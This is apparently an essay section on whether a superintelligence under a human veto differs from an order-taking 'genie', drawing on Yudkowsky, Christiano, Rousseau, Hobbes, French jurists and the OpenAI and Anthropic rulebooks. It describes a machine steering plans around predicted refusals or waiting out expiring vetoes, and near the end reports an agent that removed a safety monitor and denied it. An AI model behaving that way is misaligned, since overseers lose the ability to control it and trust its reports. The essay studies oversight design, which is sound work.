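Yudkowsky noted an advantage of a sovereign over a genie. A genie's users are tempted to abuse it for as long as they have it, since they can do so with any order. A sovereign's builders are tempted mainly while they are building it, when they may not yet have much more power than anyone else. A veto holder has less scope for abuse than a genie's user. She could refuse everything until the machine offered to make her rich, but this would be slower than ordering it to, and easier for other people to notice.

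### The case for something closer to a genie

Designers could give Bostrom's preview to a genie as easily as to a sovereign. Yudkowsky's description of a working genie includes a similar step, in which the machine describes its plan and the probable consequences so that people can check them before it acts. If a cautious genie and a sovereign subject to a veto both wait for approval, calling them different kinds of machine may seem pedantic.

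If both sovereigns and genies can have a preview, people can't tell which type a machine is just by seeing it wait for approval. They still have to find out where its plan came from.

A better argument for the genie is that orders specify very little. Told to "cure malaria", the genie still has to choose the drug, design the factories and decide which countries receive the first doses, so nearly all of its plan comes from the machine, as a sovereign's does. A sovereign might propose the same plan on its own initiative. The committee would read the same description and approve it, and just as many people would recover. In a case like this, the only difference is whether the humans or the machine first thought of curing malaria.

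This is right about any plan the sovereign proposes, but a veto doesn't let people choose what it proposes. People who want a cure can order one from a genie, but if a sovereign offers them telescopes instead, they can only refuse. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace observes that the more people direct a machine, the less it has to direct itself, but that either the people or the machine must care about the goals. A bare veto lets people oversee the machine but not direct it, so the goals still have to come from the machine.

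The same system can also look like a genie or a sovereign depending on how closely someone looks. A programmer who tells a coding agent to fix a bug has given it an order. The agent then decides which commands to run and may ask permission for each one. Someone who saw only those commands would think the agent was a sovereign under prior approval, since it initiates each command and the programmer only allows it. Over the whole job, the agent is closer to a genie because the programmer requested the work. A superintelligence under a bare veto also needs permission to act, but no human gave it the original request.

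### If the machine could predict every refusal

Some people might argue that the difference disappears once the machine is clever enough. A superintelligence that could predict every refusal would propose only plans that people accept, so everything it did would have their consent. It would then seem to serve them just as a genie does.

People can accept a plan they would not have chosen. Suppose a restaurant has 40 dishes, and a regular customer would eat 30 of them but always orders the soup. A waiter who predicts her order brings the soup, while one who predicts only what she would send back can bring any of the 30. If lobster is among them and earns him the most commission, he will bring it every night. Both waiters may know her tastes equally well, and she never sends anything back to either.

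Likewise, an AI that predicted people's orders and carried them out would cool the hot city by 3 degrees, while one that only avoided refusals could cool it by 6. Either AI could have a perfect record of acceptance.

A sovereign with a brake would behave like a genie if the veto holder rejected every plan except her favourite. She would have to know that the machine could carry out that plan, and be willing to accept the fallback, which is what happens if she approves nothing. The machine would also have to prefer her favourite to the fallback.

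Paul Christiano proposed a better version of the argument in the comments on Arbital's article. He imagined modifying a safe genie so that it consulted its user only occasionally. The rest of the time, it would predict what she would have said and act on that. Christiano thought a machine could hardly carry out instructions well without this ability, and that involving a person in every important decision would soon become impractical. He claimed that the modified machine could fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or if the original genie would have failed too. It would not, for example, predict that its user would give an order that obviously led to her death.

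This machine predicts orders, like the waiter who brings the soup. Yudkowsky accepted much of the reasoning but doubted that most genies worth building could predict people reliably at the most critical moments. He compared the problem to ten barrels that a person can look into and a machine can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The machine reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but it contains white balls. The person would call this an obvious blunder, but the machine could not have predicted the right answer from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought such cases were the reason to keep asking real people.

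Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a user would make in about one round of instructions in a hundred. In any single round, she most likely won't make it, so a machine that always acts on the most likely answer will proceed without it every time. But if each round is independent, the real user has a 63 percent chance of making the remark at least once in a hundred rounds.

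Yudkowsky's most serious worry was that a machine searching for plans people would approve might correctly predict their approval of a plan that would kill them, because they would approve it by mistake. Christiano answered that he was making a narrower claim, that an AI which worked well with human involvement could also work well with very little of it, given good enough predictions. He had already accepted that something might go wrong if a machine optimised its plans so that a predictor of human objections would not flag them, and he thought a machine should never do this. A sovereign that plans around predicted refusals does almost exactly that. The prediction argument is therefore weakest for the kind of machine that a bare veto is supposed to control.

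### Whether the person who ratifies is the real ruler

"Sovereign" also has a political meaning, where it refers to whoever has final authority over the laws, whether or not they write them or govern from day to day. Someone could therefore argue that people with a veto would be the political sovereign even if the superintelligence wrote every plan.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) offers the best support for this view. Rousseau held that a law is void unless the people have ratified it in person. He also thought ordinary citizens were poorly equipped to draft good laws. The ideal drafter would be a "superior intelligence" that understood human passions without feeling them. This lawgiver would have no right to enact even a wise draft, because only the people could make it law. If a superintelligence needed human approval before acting, Rousseau's theory would seem to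 make it a drafter and leave the people in charge.

Rousseau saw that the people might not understand what they were ratifying. In his account, lawgivers could not explain their reasons in terms everyone would follow, so they often claimed that their laws came from the gods. A committee that approved plans out of awe for the machine would be much like the people who accepted laws because they believed this claim.

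In the dedication of his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Rousseau praised the idea of letting only magistrates propose new laws, since this would discourage rash changes. But in *The Social Contract* he wanted the people to meet on fixed dates that no government could cancel. Each meeting would open with two votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to leave the present officials in charge of it. The citizens would answer yes or no, as a veto holder does, but they could also remove whoever wrote the proposals, which a bare veto does not allow.

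The historian Richard Tuck traces this separation of sovereignty from government in *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016). He argues that it made democracy possible in large modern states, where the people can't govern every day but can vote on the basic laws under which others govern. The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in the 1640s that a people that elects a king for a limited time can remain sovereign while he rules, just as an ordinary king keeps his crown while he sleeps.

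Hobbes added that the people must be able to meet again without the king's permission. If they can assemble only when he summons them, sovereignty has passed to him. Similarly, someone with a bare veto decides only when the superintelligence submits a plan, so the superintelligence controls when she is consulted and about what. Under prior approval, she at least knows that nothing will happen until she answers, whereas under a right of objection, she may learn only afterwards that her silence counted as consent.

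Massachusetts shows what voters can do when they have more than a veto. In 1778 its towns rejected a constitution that the state legislature had drafted. They then elected a special convention to write another, which they approved in 1780. With only a bare veto over the legislature's proposals, they would have had to wait for the legislature to try again.

The French jurist Raymond Carré de Malberg drew a finer distinction between assent that helps to make a law and a veto that only resists one. *La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher*, a study of how French legal scholars have interpreted Montesquieu's power to reject, sets out his argument. A king is part of the body that makes laws if no law can exist without his assent, but a king with only a veto stands outside that body and defends himself against it.

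Carré de Malberg based the contrast between prior approval and a right of objection partly on the French constitution of 1791, under which the king could hold up a law through two legislatures. If a third passed it again, the constitution treated him as having assented. Carré de Malberg also drew on German jurists who held that the chambers helped to settle a law's content, but that only the monarch's command gave it force. On this theory, a committee whose prior approval a superintelligence needed would be part of the lawmaker, and even the supreme part, without drafting anything. A committee with only a right of objection would be outside the lawmaker. If its refusals could expire, as the king's did, a superintelligence that could wait long enough would always get its proposals through eventually.

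Charles Eisenmann, another French jurist, rejected the contrast. Montesquieu had plainly counted the monarch's power to reject as a share in making laws, and had treated approval as merely a decision not to reject. Eisenmann also thought the two powers were logically the same, because a right to approve is useful in practice because its holder can withhold approval. The French study largely agrees with him about Montesquieu. It argues that Carré de Malberg reshaped Montesquieu's idea to fit a theory he already held, but faults Eisenmann for treating the power to reject as purely legislative.

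Eisenmann's logic holds as long as the person always answers. A committee that says yes or no to every plan will get the same results whether the rule is prior approval or a right of objection. But if the committee says nothing, the plan is blocked under the first rule and goes ahead under the second. Carré de Malberg probably misread Montesquieu, but he was right that needing someone's agreement is different from only needing to avoid her objection.

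Maurice Hauriou, a third jurist in the study, thought that a public body can have the power to block a function only if it shares in that function. On his view, even a committee with only a right of objection would take some part in governing. This seems reasonable, but taking part in governing is much less than being the political sovereign. Rousseau and Hobbes both required the people to have some power they could use without being asked, and a bare veto doesn't give them one.

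### What two developers require of their models

Leading AI developers publish documents that set out who directs their models and who can stop them. These documents cover systems well short of a superintelligence, but they show whether the developers have chosen a sovereign with a brake or a genie.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its GPT models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". A machine that pursued this goal on its own would be a sovereign. OpenAI objected that if it trained models to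 decide which instructions to obey by what was good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a principle on oversight that the October revision added. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or replace it or shut it down, and must obey an instruction to pause or stop. It may not hide information, obstruct corrections or evade monitoring, and this also applies to people's control over future models. OpenAI's reason is that the model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident. No instruction in a conversation can override this principle. If GPT disagrees with an authorised decision, it should raise its concerns through a legitimate channel where one exists.

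OpenAI also rejects treating a predicted answer as a real one. Under a passage of its Model Spec that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, GPT may help people reflect on a choice they might regret, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. 日本時事新聞 reports an example from the Spec in which a user who once asked GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate cake. GPT should ask whether he means to make an exception or would like to wait before deciding, rather than place the order at once or flatly refuse.

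The Spec includes something like prior approval. GPT needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request implied, or that would harm other people beyond what social norms allow. This protects people from the parts of a plan they did not ask for, but they still give the order. In October, OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override.

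By the four tests, OpenAI is describing a genie with wide and growing discretion. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly have to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, without departing from what people intend or escaping their supervision. As a model fills in more of these gaps, it supplies more of the content, even if a person gave the order.

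The Spec describes an aim, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, which is closer to what a sovereign would need. But for the current period of AI development, it asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. If Anthropic decides through its proper processes to stop or retrain a model, Claude may say it disagrees, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or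 try to escape to prevent this.

Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build products on it and from users, so people normally start the work and set its goal. But Claude can refuse an order, even Anthropic's, as a "conscientious objector" if it considers the task seriously wrong. It should then aim only to stay out of the work, without using its refusal to steer what happens instead. In these cases, people make the proposals and Claude has something close to a bare veto over its own part in them, which reverses the arrangement in which a superintelligence proposes and humans accept or reject.
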